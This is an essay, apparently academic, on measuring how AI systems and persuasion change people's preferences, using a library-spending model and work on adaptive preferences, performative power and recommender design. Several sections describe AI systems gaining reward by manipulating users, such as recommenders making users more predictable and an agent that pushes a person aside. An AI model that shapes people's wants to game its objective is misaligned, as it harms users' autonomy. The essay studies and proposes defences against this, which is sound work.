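Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if they shift in favour of whatever people have. Suppose residents with a library would rather have a park. If their preferences are adaptive, they will still prefer the park after it replaces the library. He showed that, under further conditions, a series of changes cannot lead back to its starting point if people prefer each change by the preferences they hold before making it. Economists could then still speak of progress when tastes change.

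The reasoning is simple with two options. Residents who switched from the library to the park still prefer the park, so they won't vote to switch back. If they always preferred whatever they lacked, they would switch back and forth forever.

With three options, this condition isn't enough. Suppose residents with a library rank a park first, then the library, then a pool. Those with a park rank the pool first, then the park, then the library, and those with a pool rank the library first, then the pool, then the park. After every move, residents prefer what they have to what they gave up. Yet they will vote to move from the library to the park, then to the pool, and then back to the library.

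This cannot happen if we also assume that each option has a fixed underlying value and people add a constant bonus to whichever they have. Suppose the library is worth 10, the park 13 and the pool 16, with a bonus of 2. Residents with the library value it at 12, so they accept the park at 13. They then value the park at 15, so they accept the pool at 16. They now value the pool at 18 and stay. Each switch they accept must raise the underlying value by more than 2, so they can never return to the library.

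But residents may also stop too early. If the bonus is 8, they value the library at 18 and refuse both alternatives, while identical people who started with a pool keep the pool. Neither group would vote to change places with the other.

The result also does not support cuts that people oppose and later get used to. In the half-responsive city, spending falls from 50 to 35 in the second period. By then residents want 70, so they would rather have kept the 50. The same is true of every later cut, so no cut counts as an improvement, however well residents adapt afterwards.

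The fully responsive city is a harder case. Its residents approve each cut just before it happens, and spending falls from 100 to 10.7 without ever rising. But von Weizsäcker's reasoning assumes that preferences change because of what people have, and here a persuasion system changes them. Residents can approve every step towards a spending level that somebody else chose. If the administration kept changing its target, they could even approve a series of changes that returned spending to where it started.

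### Governing the path of preferences

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want and ask how to govern the change. They include a person's preferences in the state of the system, alongside the outside world and the person's beliefs about it. An AI system's actions can change all three, and so can the way its designers present options and ask for feedback.

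The designer's task is then to improve the person's well-being within limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. One of the limits, bounded influence, caps how far a system may move someone. In slightly simplified notation, the gap at time *t* is:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average preferences at *t* under *π*, average preferences at *t* under *π*₀)

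Here *π* is the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and *π*₀ is a reference policy used for comparison. The function *d* measures the distance between two sets of preferences, and the averages are over the different ways events might turn out. A policy is acceptable only if:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*

*B* is the total influence the system may have over the whole period up to *T*, and *δ* is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

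If the reference policy in the fully responsive city is no persuasion, residents would keep wanting 100 under that policy. The gap is 20 after one period, 36 after two and 89.3 after ten, and it totals about 643 over the ten periods. With *δ* = 20, the persuasion system could lower residents' wishes to 80 but no further. If it held them there, the gap would total 200, and spending at period ten would be 80 instead of 10.7.

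The formula has two weaknesses as a measure of influence. The second condition limits distance from the reference path, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. With *δ* = 20, a system could move residents' wishes from 20 units below that path to 20 above it in one period. The formula also compares averages, so it would register no influence by a system equally likely to raise or lower a resident's wishes by 50 units.

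Another of their limits requires that people endorse the result according to the preferences they have at the end. Residents of the fully responsive city would endorse it, since they end up wanting exactly what they get. Kanwal and Tran also propose that AI systems should not increase people's factual errors, which would rule out some forms of persuasion but not appeals to taste. They leave others to choose the reference policy and the size of the limits, and say that this choice is partly moral.

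### Circular responsiveness and performative power

The main objection to the feedback view is that it can treat preferences produced by influence as if people had brought them to the process, as in the city where *r* = 1. The one-off response there is low, but that doesn't show whether persuasion or honest teaching lowered it. An analyst who accepts whatever preferences emerge from the process has no grounds to object either way.

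In *Performative Power* (2022), Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner offer a way to measure the other direction of influence. A prediction is performative if making it changes what it predicts. For example, a video service might predict that someone will watch cooking videos, show her little else, and turn out to be right. Performative power is the ability of a firm running such a system to change the people who use it:

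power = the largest value, over the actions *f* open to the firm, of the average over people *u* of the expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_*f*(*u*)

Here *z*(*u*) is how a person behaves now, as recorded in data, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is how she would behave if the firm took action *f*. We can apply this to the library model by using stated wishes as the behaviour. If the administration can either leave the persuasion system off or run it for ten periods, it has a power of 89.3 units per resident.

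Hardt and colleagues show why this matters for responsiveness. A firm with little performative power can do no better than serve people as they appear in its current data, but a firm with a lot of it can gain by steering them towards more profitable behaviour. Its predictions may then become more accurate and its users may appear better served because the users have changed. Accurate predictions and apparently well-served users are therefore weaker evidence of good service when a system has more performative power.

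### Whether contest can be measured

Supporters of the feedback view can reply that changes in preference should count only if they happen under open contest, where rivals can argue their case and people can object. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg gives a related reason to value contest. He argues that democratic institutions are justified because they are the least likely to be captured by one group and made to serve only its interests.

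The reply needs a separate measure, because contest does not raise the one-off response. Suppose a library campaign in the fully responsive city starts pulling residents towards 200 units, with the same strength of 0.2 as the administration's system. The two pulls cancel, so residents still want 100. But the one-off response after ten periods falls from 0.107 to 0.006, because both campaigns reduce any change of mind residents have on their own. By that measure, the library campaign has made residents less influential.

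The persuader's own leverage shows more clearly whether its influence is contested. Without the campaign, a one-unit rise in the administration's target raises residents' wishes at period ten by 0.89 units; with the campaign, it raises them by 0.50. But this measure also depends on which action the analyst considers. Switching the administration's system off entirely would change residents' wishes by 89.3 units with or without the campaign, because an unopposed campaign would pull them almost all the way to 200.

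A single AI system that serves most people is the hardest case. In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that monopolies have the most performative power, that personalisation increases it, and that competition and outside options reduce it. A dominant assistant that knows each user well would combine the features that increase this power.

Counting providers is an unreliable way to measure contest in this setting, because one assistant that presents opposing arguments fairly might offer more of it than five that favour the same conclusions. The system's effect is also difficult to measure directly. Researchers would normally compare users with non-users, but if most of a city uses the same assistant, the remaining residents hear its arguments from their neighbours. The company that runs the assistant could vary its answers at random, but outsiders would then depend on that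 company to run the test.

Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating a lower bound on performative power from sudden differences in how platforms display content, such as the difference between first and second place in a list. This method requires little knowledge of the rest of the market. It works well for clicks but is much less informative about an assistant that has spent years influencing how someone thinks her city should spend its money.

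Disch's test suggests looking for objections, but residents who raise none may be satisfied, uninformed or thoroughly persuaded. Researchers could give a random sample of residents the strongest opposing case from a source outside the system. If many changed their minds, they probably hadn't been hearing that case in ordinary life. If few did, the residents might have considered the case already, or they might resemble the participants in the health care experiment who heard one side repeatedly and then rejected the other. It is therefore easier to find evidence that contest is missing than evidence that it is working.

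Researchers can check some of the conditions for contesting a decision without having to infer what anyone thinks. They can find out whether residents learned of a proposed library closure in time to object, and whether an opponent could reach her neighbours without going through the assistant. They can also look for cases in which objections changed the decision.

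## The view that influence should be measured against a pre-influence baseline

Supporters of a pre-influence baseline compare outcomes with what people wanted before someone influenced them, or would want now if nobody had. They do this because influence can remove people's reasons to object, and looking for objections won't detect it when that happens. For example, residents who no longer want a library won't turn up to defend it. In the fully responsive city, this comparison gives a shortfall of 89.3 units, although a survey at period ten would find no gap.

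### Power that works by shaping wants

The political theorist Steven Lukes gave the classic argument for this kind of comparison in *Power* (2005, first published in 1974). Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven by recording who got their way when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep issues off the agenda, though researchers can still find the grievances of those shut out. Lukes thought both approaches missed a third form of power, the "supreme exercise of power", in which powerful people shape what others want so that those others have no grievance.

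Lukes argued that any claim that A has exercised power over B implies the counterfactual that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. In an open conflict, B's stated preference supplies this counterfactual. If there is no conflict, the researcher needs indirect evidence of what B would have wanted and must also explain how A changed it.

Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago took action against pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep pollution from becoming an issue, although the company did very little. East Chicago gives only a rough idea of what people in Gary might have demanded without a dominant employer,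 because Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago didn't. Crenson found that party strength also affected whether pollution became an issue. The study is also stronger evidence that people in Gary didn't demand cleaner air than that they didn't want it.

Researchers can also watch what happens when power relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when people get a chance to escape a low position. Lukes cites the mass conversions of Indian Untouchables to religions that preached equality, which suggest that they had not accepted the caste system as fully as outsiders supposed. He admits that such evidence is never conclusive. People who leave at the first chance may have wanted to all along without saying so, in which case nobody had shaped their wants.

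### Who is to say what people would want?

Lukes's critics asked who could know what people would want under conditions that don't exist and perhaps never will. Lukes had answered in 1974 that B, the person subject to A's power, must decide by choosing independently of that power, for example through democratic participation. Benton replied that an outside observer still has to decide when A's influence has fallen far enough for B's answer to count, and whether some third party has influenced B instead. If we imagine B with a completely different upbringing, it isn't clear that we are still talking about B. Hay, another critic, objected to the idea that an academic in an ivory tower can see the genuine interests of people too deluded to see them for themselves.

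Lukes conceded in 2005 that his view needs an external standpoint, because nobody can show that power has shaped a person's wants by looking only at those wants. But he denied that there is one correct list of a person's real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain and how, and the researcher has to justify both.

In the half-responsive city, the baseline should be 34.9 units for measuring what the persuasion system did, and 100 for measuring what the administration did by every route. Lukes's answer makes both comparisons legitimate, but it also lets two careful analysts report very different losses of influence in the same city.

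A baseline measure can avoid part of this dispute. Lukes's idea of domination combines a causal claim, that A changed what B wants, with a judgement that the change was against B's interests. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* gives Marx's concept of ideology a similar structure, in which ideological beliefs are false in a way that does not serve the people who accept them. An analyst who calculates a shortfall of 89.3 needs only the causal claim. She has to decide which influences to remove, but not whether libraries are good for residents.

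### Four baselines

Analysts can choose among at least four baselines, and each needs different data. The figures below are for period ten in the half-responsive city, where actual spending is 1.4. The neutral substitute in this example is an information service that presents both sides and pulls residents towards 80 units as strongly as the persuasion system pulls them towards zero.

| Baseline | Data it needs | Baseline preference | Shortfall in spending |
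|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot before exposure | A survey or other record from before the system arrived | 100 | 98.6 |
| Path without the system | An experiment that withholds the system, or a causal model of how preferences change without it | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Path under a neutral substitute | A definition of the substitute, and a trial or model of its effects | 54.7 | 53.2 |
| Unexposed comparison group | Surveys of both groups, and evidence that they would otherwise have changed alike | 34.9, if the other group's administration is also half-responsive | 33.5 |

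A snapshot of what people want requires the fewest assumptions, but it has to be taken before the system influences them. Comparing later preferences with the snapshot also counts every change as the system's influence, including changes that would have happened anyway.

Measuring against the path without the system comes closer to what most people mean by the system's effect. But for some systems, it is unclear what "without" means. A video service with millions of items has to show them in some order, so an analyst who removes its recommender must put something else in its place. Any replacement favours somebody. For example, a feed that shows the newest videos first gives more space to people who post often.

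Researchers can use a comparison group to observe the baseline instead of modelling it, but they have to choose the group well. If the neighbouring city had a fully responsive administration, its residents would still want 100 units, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the effects of adaptation to the persuasion system. Unexposed people also talk to exposed people. If the comparison group heard the system's arguments from friends at half strength, its members would want 10.7 units instead of 34.9, and the measured shortfall would drop from 33.5 to 9.3. A system can therefore appear less influential because its influence has spread to the comparison group.

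### Forecasting how a recommender would change its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) combined a snapshot with a neutral substitute as baselines. They wanted designers to be able to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and to train it to avoid suspicious changes.

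The method starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose. A neural network learns to predict the user's next choice from these records, but it must first estimate the user's preferences. A fixed rule then turns that estimate into a probability for each item on offer, assuming that people are more likely to choose items that match their preferences. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices agree with the recorded ones, so it can learn how preferences change even though nobody has measured them.

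Carroll and colleagues forecast the effects of a new recommender by having it offer items to a simulated user. They draw the user's choice from the network's predictions, add the offer and the choice to the user's history, and repeat the process. The average over many runs shows how preferences would probably develop.

The forecast depends on the fixed rule. If someone clicks on alarming headlines because they worry her, the network may predict that she likes them. The estimates remained good in tests with a somewhat inaccurate rule, but a larger error in the rule made them worse.

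The designers then need to know which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They list a few "safe" ones and measure how far the forecast departs from them:

distance = sum over *t* of the expected value of [*x*(*t*) · *u*(*t*) − *x*(*t*) · *s*(*t*)]

Here *x*(*t*) is the item the user chooses at time *t*, *u*(*t*) is what she prefers at that time, and *s*(*t*) is what she would prefer after a safe change. The dot stands for how well the item matches the preferences. The distance is large if the user likes what she chooses but would not have liked it with her safe preferences.

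Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for *s*(*t*), the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that showed her random items. Ideally they would have used the preferences of someone who could absorb all the available content without a feed selecting it for her. No such person exists, so they used random items as an approximation, because a random recommender at least isn't optimized for any goal.

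A random selection still reflects the catalogue it is drawn from. The simulated catalogue covered all types of content evenly, but on a service where nine in ten videos favoured one political party, a random feed would show everyone mostly videos favouring that party.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to check the network's estimates against true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. An item's match with a preference is scored 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

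They trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that rewards good results over a whole series of actions. The unpenalised recommender's only goal was engagement, meaning how well the chosen items matched users' current preferences. The penalised one also had to choose well by the two baselines, with equal weight on all three. These are their total scores:

| Preferences used for scoring | Unpenalised | Penalised |
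|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender induced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those a random recommender would have induced | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender satisfied the preferences it had induced very well, but it satisfied users' initial preferences no better than items picked without regard to those preferences. Engagement figures alone would not have revealed this circular responsiveness.

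The unpenalised recommender had learned to make its users more predictable. Carroll and colleagues had set up two regions of the circle where users chose more consistently and so were easier to engage. When shown random items, users tended to drift towards the nearer region. The recommender pushed them towards the farther one, where their choices were most consistent. A recommender that considered only the next choice pushed them the same way but less strongly, and scored 5.71 for engagement and 1.99 when judged by users' initial preferences.

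The penalised recommender unsurprisingly scored well by the two baselines, since Carroll and colleagues trained it on them. Its loss of engagement is more informative. They describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising would probably not consider slight.

The scores in the table also come from tests with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's score by initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. An auditor using such a network might detect a problem but underestimate its size.

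Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would gain by changing its users. Their results show that the method can detect and limit such changes if they occur, but not how often real recommenders cause them. The penalty also discourages any change that isn't on the safe list, including harmless ones. When Carroll and others compared training objectives in 2024, they found that the objectives tended either to encourage unwanted influence or to make systems too cautious.

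### Removing the incentive to change preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to design AI systems that gain nothing by changing people's preferences. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if the right state for it is hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

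An ordinary system chooses the action *a* that gives the highest reward *R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is how people's preferences turn out if it takes that action. It can therefore raise its reward by changing *Z*. Farquhar and colleagues replace this with:

*R*(*a*, *Z*(*d*))

Here *d* is a default action. The system receives the reward its action would have produced if preferences had developed as they would under the default. This differs from a controlled direct effect, in which the analyst holds preferences at a chosen level.

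Suppose an AI administrator in the half-responsive city is rewarded for narrowing the gap between what residents want the city to spend on libraries and what it does spend. In the second period the gap is 35 with persuasion and 45 without it, so the administrator gets more reward if it persuades residents to want less. Under the new objective, the designers calculate the gap from the 90 units residents would want without persuasion, whatever the administrator has told them. The administrator can then increase its reward by spending more on libraries but not by talking residents out of them.

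Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with the new objective takes the long path, because the designers score the short one as if the person were still there. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the objective removes its reason to push the person in without giving it a reason to avoid benefiting from an accident.

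The designers still need a baseline for *Z*. They can simulate preferences under a policy they trust, use a rule for how preferences normally change, or freeze preferences at their present state. Farquhar and colleagues show that ordinary experiments can't identify the quantity designers need over more than one time step, so designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions.

### Why the effect can remain

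Removing an incentive to change preferences doesn't stop a system from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulation where people became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. All three baselines slowed preference change compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, which in this simulation was enough to strengthen those tastes. Even a recommender that picked topics at random changed preferences somewhat, which is a reason not to treat random recommendations as free of influence.

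Their method is therefore safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability. They suggest that political preferences might meet this condition, because such preferences already withstand pressure from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. For example, the content that most interests someone with a particular view of the world might also radicalise her. A system that aimed only to interest her would then radicalise her, even though it gained nothing from the change.

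Carroll and colleagues' penalty can also discourage accidental changes. It scores the items people choose after their preferences have shifted, so the score falls if they start choosing things they wouldn't have liked before, whether or not the system had any incentive to cause the shift. This approach is more useful for measuring influence, because residents who go from wanting 100 units to wanting 10.7 have changed by the same amount whatever the system's incentives were.

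### Baselines that earlier influences shaped

Other people had already influenced the residents who wanted 100 units at the start. Perhaps a library campaign had persuaded them a decade earlier, so it seems arbitrary to use its results as the baseline for judging the next campaign.

The measure is how far a particular influence moved the residents from their earlier view. That distance is the same whether the earlier view came from a campaign, their parents or long reflection, so 100 need not have been their true preference. Criticism of this kind does defeat the stronger claim that the baseline shows what people want free of all influence.

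A practical problem remains if earlier versions of the same system shaped the baseline. Suppose a company tests each new version of its recommender against the current one, and each version moves users five units further than the last. After ten versions users have moved 50 units, but each test has measured a shift of only five. Carroll and colleagues saw a related problem in their own forecasts, because users whom past recommenders had already pushed to extremes would make a poor starting point. They trained a second network to infer users' initial preferences from later choices, then simulated a different recommender from the beginning. This method was generally less accurate than their other estimates, and it can't recover anything from before a person joined the service. A company could avoid the problem by keeping a small random group of users on a neutral substitute from the start,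 but it would have to do so before anyone knew whether this was necessary.

### Baselines that age

A snapshot of people's preferences becomes less reliable over time, because people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system. A recommender that always served users' initial preferences would resemble the AI assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, which held people to values that no longer suited their surroundings. Carroll and colleagues also say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

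The path without the system avoids this problem because it changes with events. But small errors in predicting that path accumulate. Suppose an analyst in the half-responsive city thinks that residents adapt to spending at a rate of 0.1 per period, when the true rate is 0.2. After one period, her baseline is 95 instead of 90. After ten, it is 59.9 instead of 34.9, so she attributes to persuasion a 25-unit drop that adaptation caused.

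Researchers also cannot always recover the baseline by switching the system off, as an experiment with the feed of the social network X found. People may keep the habits, beliefs and contacts they acquired while it was on. If someone has used an AI assistant since childhood, there may be no useful answer to what she would want without it. This is Benton's worry about whether we are still talking about the same person. A pre-influence baseline works best for measuring influence over months or a few years, in systems that people began to use recently.

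### Teaching that looks like interference

If influence is measured by how far preferences move from the baseline, an honest engineer who convinces residents that their library buildings are beyond repair gets the same score as a persuasion system that moves their preferences equally far.

Lukes was undecided about such cases, answering "yes and no" when asked whether rational persuasion is a form of power. The engineer causes residents to think something they would not otherwise have thought. But they accept her reasons for themselves, so it seems odd to say she has exercised power over them.

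An influence can also free people from an earlier one. Lukes mentions women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose members soon lost respect for traditions of deference they had once accepted. If the baseline is what the women thought before they joined, the groups interfered a great deal. Lukes would use the same women as evidence of what others might want if they had more freedom to choose, provided the groups had not pressured their members. His baseline is the absence of domination, which may come after an influence as well as before it.

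Defenders of the baseline can treat distance from it as a reason to investigate rather than proof of wrongdoing, as Carroll and colleagues intend. An auditor with time to look into each case can use the measure this way, but it gives little guidance to a system that has to decide automatically whether to tell residents about the buildings.

Another option is to include good teaching in the baseline. Suppose an accurate report on the buildings would by itself have lowered residents' wishes from 100 units to 60. The analyst can use a city that received only the report as the neutral substitute and attribute the further fall, from 60 to 10.7, to the persuasion system. She must then decide which information to include and whether residents had a fair chance to question it, so she is judging the way their preferences changed as well as measuring how far they moved.

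## The view that what counts is how a preference was formed

Some philosophers think an analyst should judge openly and from the start how people acquired their preferences, because choosing a date or baseline cannot replace that judgement.

Suppose we rename the library model's persuasion term "good teaching" and take *G* = 0 to be what residents would want if they understood that the buildings are beyond repair. The numbers stay the same, as they did when an honest engineer replaced the persuasion system, but we interpret them differently. In the fully responsive city, the 89.3-unit fall now measures how much residents have learned, and the low one-off response shows that early mistakes wear off.

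The best date for a survey also depends on how preferences were formed. We would trust a survey from before a persuasion system reached anyone in a city, but where good teachers had shaped people's preferences, we would trust the latest one. An analyst who has only the numbers can't tell these two cities apart, so a rule that fixes the date or baseline in advance will be wrong in one of them. She has to find out what the residents heard, whether it was true and whether they could question it.

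Influence is harder to measure when a preference was formed in more than one way. Suppose teaching and persuasion each supply half of the pull in the fully responsive city, with a strength of 0.1 each. Residents then want 10.7 at period ten. Without persuasion they would want 34.9, so persuasion seems to have lowered their wishes by about 24 units. But persuasion without teaching would have lowered them by about 65 units, from 100 to 34.9. Both figures are correct, because each influence has less left to change when the other is also present.

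### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get them, so Elster argues that his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. A council would make the same mistake if it closed a library and later defended the closure on the grounds that nobody asks for one any more.

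Elster didn't object to every adjustment to circumstances. He contrasted the fox with people who know their options are limited and deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, which he called character planning. A resident who knows the library won't reopen, and takes up birdwatching so that she will miss it less, is planning her character. Her neighbour, who gradually stops thinking about books, has adapted without noticing, though both would give a pollster the same answer.

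Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never made the distinction between adaptive preferences and character planning precise. Lack of awareness can't be the whole problem, because people come to want food and sleep without planning to. Elster also wrote that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If she suppresses the disobedient want because of that wish, Elster's rule counts this as character planning, even though her upbringing may have brainwashed her into having the wish.

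Colburn's own test is whether an influence is covert, meaning that it would no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and think they simply like it. If they learn about the advertisements, they may reject the desire or find other reasons for it, but the hidden frames alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. The fox's reasoning also depends on his being unaware of it. By contrast, if an engineer showed residents that their buildings are unsafe, this explains their views just as well when they know it influenced them. The test can therefore distinguish teaching from covert persuasion, which the model's numbers could not do.

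Other philosophers have looked for signs of adaptation in the preferences themselves. Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. For example, a resident with sour grapes might say that she has no use for a library but still pay more for a house near one. Elster thought that adaptive preferences, unlike changes that come from learning, tend to reverse when circumstances do. A city could test for this by reopening a closed library and seeing whether interest returns. This would help identify adaptation, but a successful persuasion campaign may produce views as coherent and lasting as those people learn from a good teacher.

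### Wants that people have a right to

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum argues that nobody can tell good adaptation from bad by looking only at the process. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Both changes resemble the fox's in the fable of the sour grapes, but both are probably for the best. Nussbaum says Elster's example of people under feudalism who didn't aspire to political equality is different because people have a right to political equality. She says Elster needs a theory of such rights to explain the difference.

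Nussbaum's own examples come from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and she didn't protest because she thought that was how things were and would always be. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not thought their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to question those conditions, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also cites the economist Amartya Sen on a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tend to be especially deprived of food and health care.

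The Andhra Pradesh case is awkward for any measure that treats circular responsiveness as a failure. If the state meets the women's demands, outcomes will follow preferences that it helped to create. Nussbaum counts the change as progress because clean water is a central good, and she adds that the women would not choose to go back. Her standard works well in such cases but helps much less with library spending, where reasonable people want different amounts and nobody has a right to exactly 100 units.

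### Discounting the choices of the poor

Anyone who decides which wants are deformed may get it wrong, and the people whose wants are set aside often have the least influence already. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses a book about this danger by the philosopher Serene Khader. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and she might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't think such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious.

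Khader warns outsiders not to treat people's choices as their full preferences when those people are only making the best of a bad situation. Outsiders also overlook trade-offs. A woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband may be protecting her income and physical safety, and her choice doesn't mean she places little value on her health. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

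A measure of influence could easily repeat these mistakes. Suppose a poor district asks for shorter library hours and more buses. An analyst who knows that the district has never had a good library might attribute the request to low expectations and substitute a higher number of library hours. But the residents may need the buses to get to work. If so, her correction would reduce the influence of the people it was meant to help.

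It isn't clear how common adaptation is. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Robeyns takes this as evidence that adaptation is real, but she also quotes David Clark's view that the available evidence offers only limited support. Burchardt's result has more than one possible explanation, since a teenager from a poor family may leave school because she has learned to expect little or because her family needs her wages.

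Khader's remedy is for outsiders to discuss with the people concerned what a flourishing life would involve and what stands in its way. This is practical in a village project, but an analyst with survey answers from a million people would have to hold these discussions with a sample and hope that the rest had similar reasons.

### Whether people would disown the preference

Another way to avoid overruling people is to let them judge the history of their own preferences. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman argues that a person lacks autonomy with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disavow it. For example, if a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and she has suppressed the memory, her devotion isn't autonomous if she would reject it on learning this. A person can be autonomous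 without approving of everything in her past. Christman says he might think his upbringing too restrictive and still accept the person it made him.

Christman's original test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), was slightly different. It depended on whether the person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Imagine a resident who learns that an AI system talked her out of supporting libraries. She is furious and would have resisted at the time, but she has since checked the city's accounts and still thinks the money is better spent elsewhere. She fails the original test but passes the later one. The later test seems better for measuring influence, because the original would lead an analyst to discard a view that the resident now holds for her own reasons.

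Researchers could turn the later test into an experiment by telling a random half of residents in the fully responsive city how the persuasion system had worked on them, then asking both halves what they want. If the informed half wanted 60 units while the others still wanted 10.7, disclosure would have reversed more than half of the 89.3-unit fall. Residents who had learned from the engineer would probably change their answers very little. But the disclosure is a persuasive message too, and people who hear that a machine manipulated them may drop a sound view out of anger.

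Christman adds that the person's reflection must not be so distorted that its result is guaranteed, as it might be by intimidation or a very restricted education. Otherwise, a persuader could pass the test by also controlling how people think about their past. But this condition requires somebody to decide whose reflection is sound enough, and Christman accepts that everyone's is distorted to some degree. He discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin but concludes on reflection that he feels only friendship. A test based on reflection could lead such a person to disown what he really wants.

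A preference may need more than an acceptable history. *Beyond History*, a paper on autonomy, follows Mele in arguing that people must also be autonomous in continuing to hold an attitude and in how it affects their behaviour. For example, someone may have come to love libraries freely in her youth but now have an AI assistant that steers her away from every reason to reconsider.

### Changes to prevent and changes to allow

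Nora Ammann applies a similar idea to AI in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of forum posts. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She considers a change illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to direct and correct it. Her test therefore applies while the change is happening, whereas Christman's applies afterward.

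In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann describes how a system that predicts what people want can become more accurate by making them more predictable. An AI assistant might narrow someone's tastes until she always asks for burger and fries, without anyone intending it. Ammann connects this danger with performative power, a firm's ability to change the people who use its system. A comment on the post replies that this makes the problem look specific to profit-seeking firms. Even a benevolent designer would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and a system trained to plan many steps ahead could exploit any error in the specification. The reply is convincing, because Ammann's test depends on how much control people have over a change, and a designer's good intentions don't guarantee that control.

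The danger of preventing legitimate change is easier to miss, because preventing it scores well when influence is measured as distance from a starting preference. In the city with good teachers, an AI system that intercepted the engineer's reports would keep residents wanting 100 units. They would get the 100 units they had always wanted, and the city would spend them on buildings beyond repair. Ammann also warns of value collapse, in which people come to care mainly about whatever a simple metric captures. If a city judged its libraries only by the number of loans, residents might stop noticing that they also valued a warm place to sit.

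Researchers can check whether residents could turn the system off, but if nobody does, that is as ambiguous as nobody objecting. The test is also too strict when applied to childhood. Children have little control over how their parents raise them, yet many grow up to accept the values they acquired.

### Asking people which changes they want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose asking people which changes to their preferences they would welcome. They think penalising a recommender for moving people away from a baseline is unsatisfactory because people want some of their preferences to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender would do him a favour by helping him enjoy mushrooms, but could trap him in his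 current tastes if it kept catering to them.

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these preference-change preferences and use them to help distinguish permissible change from manipulation. Someone may be happy to lose her taste for a television series by reading good criticism of it, but not because an app has shortened her attention span. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user should ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred and let her correct them.

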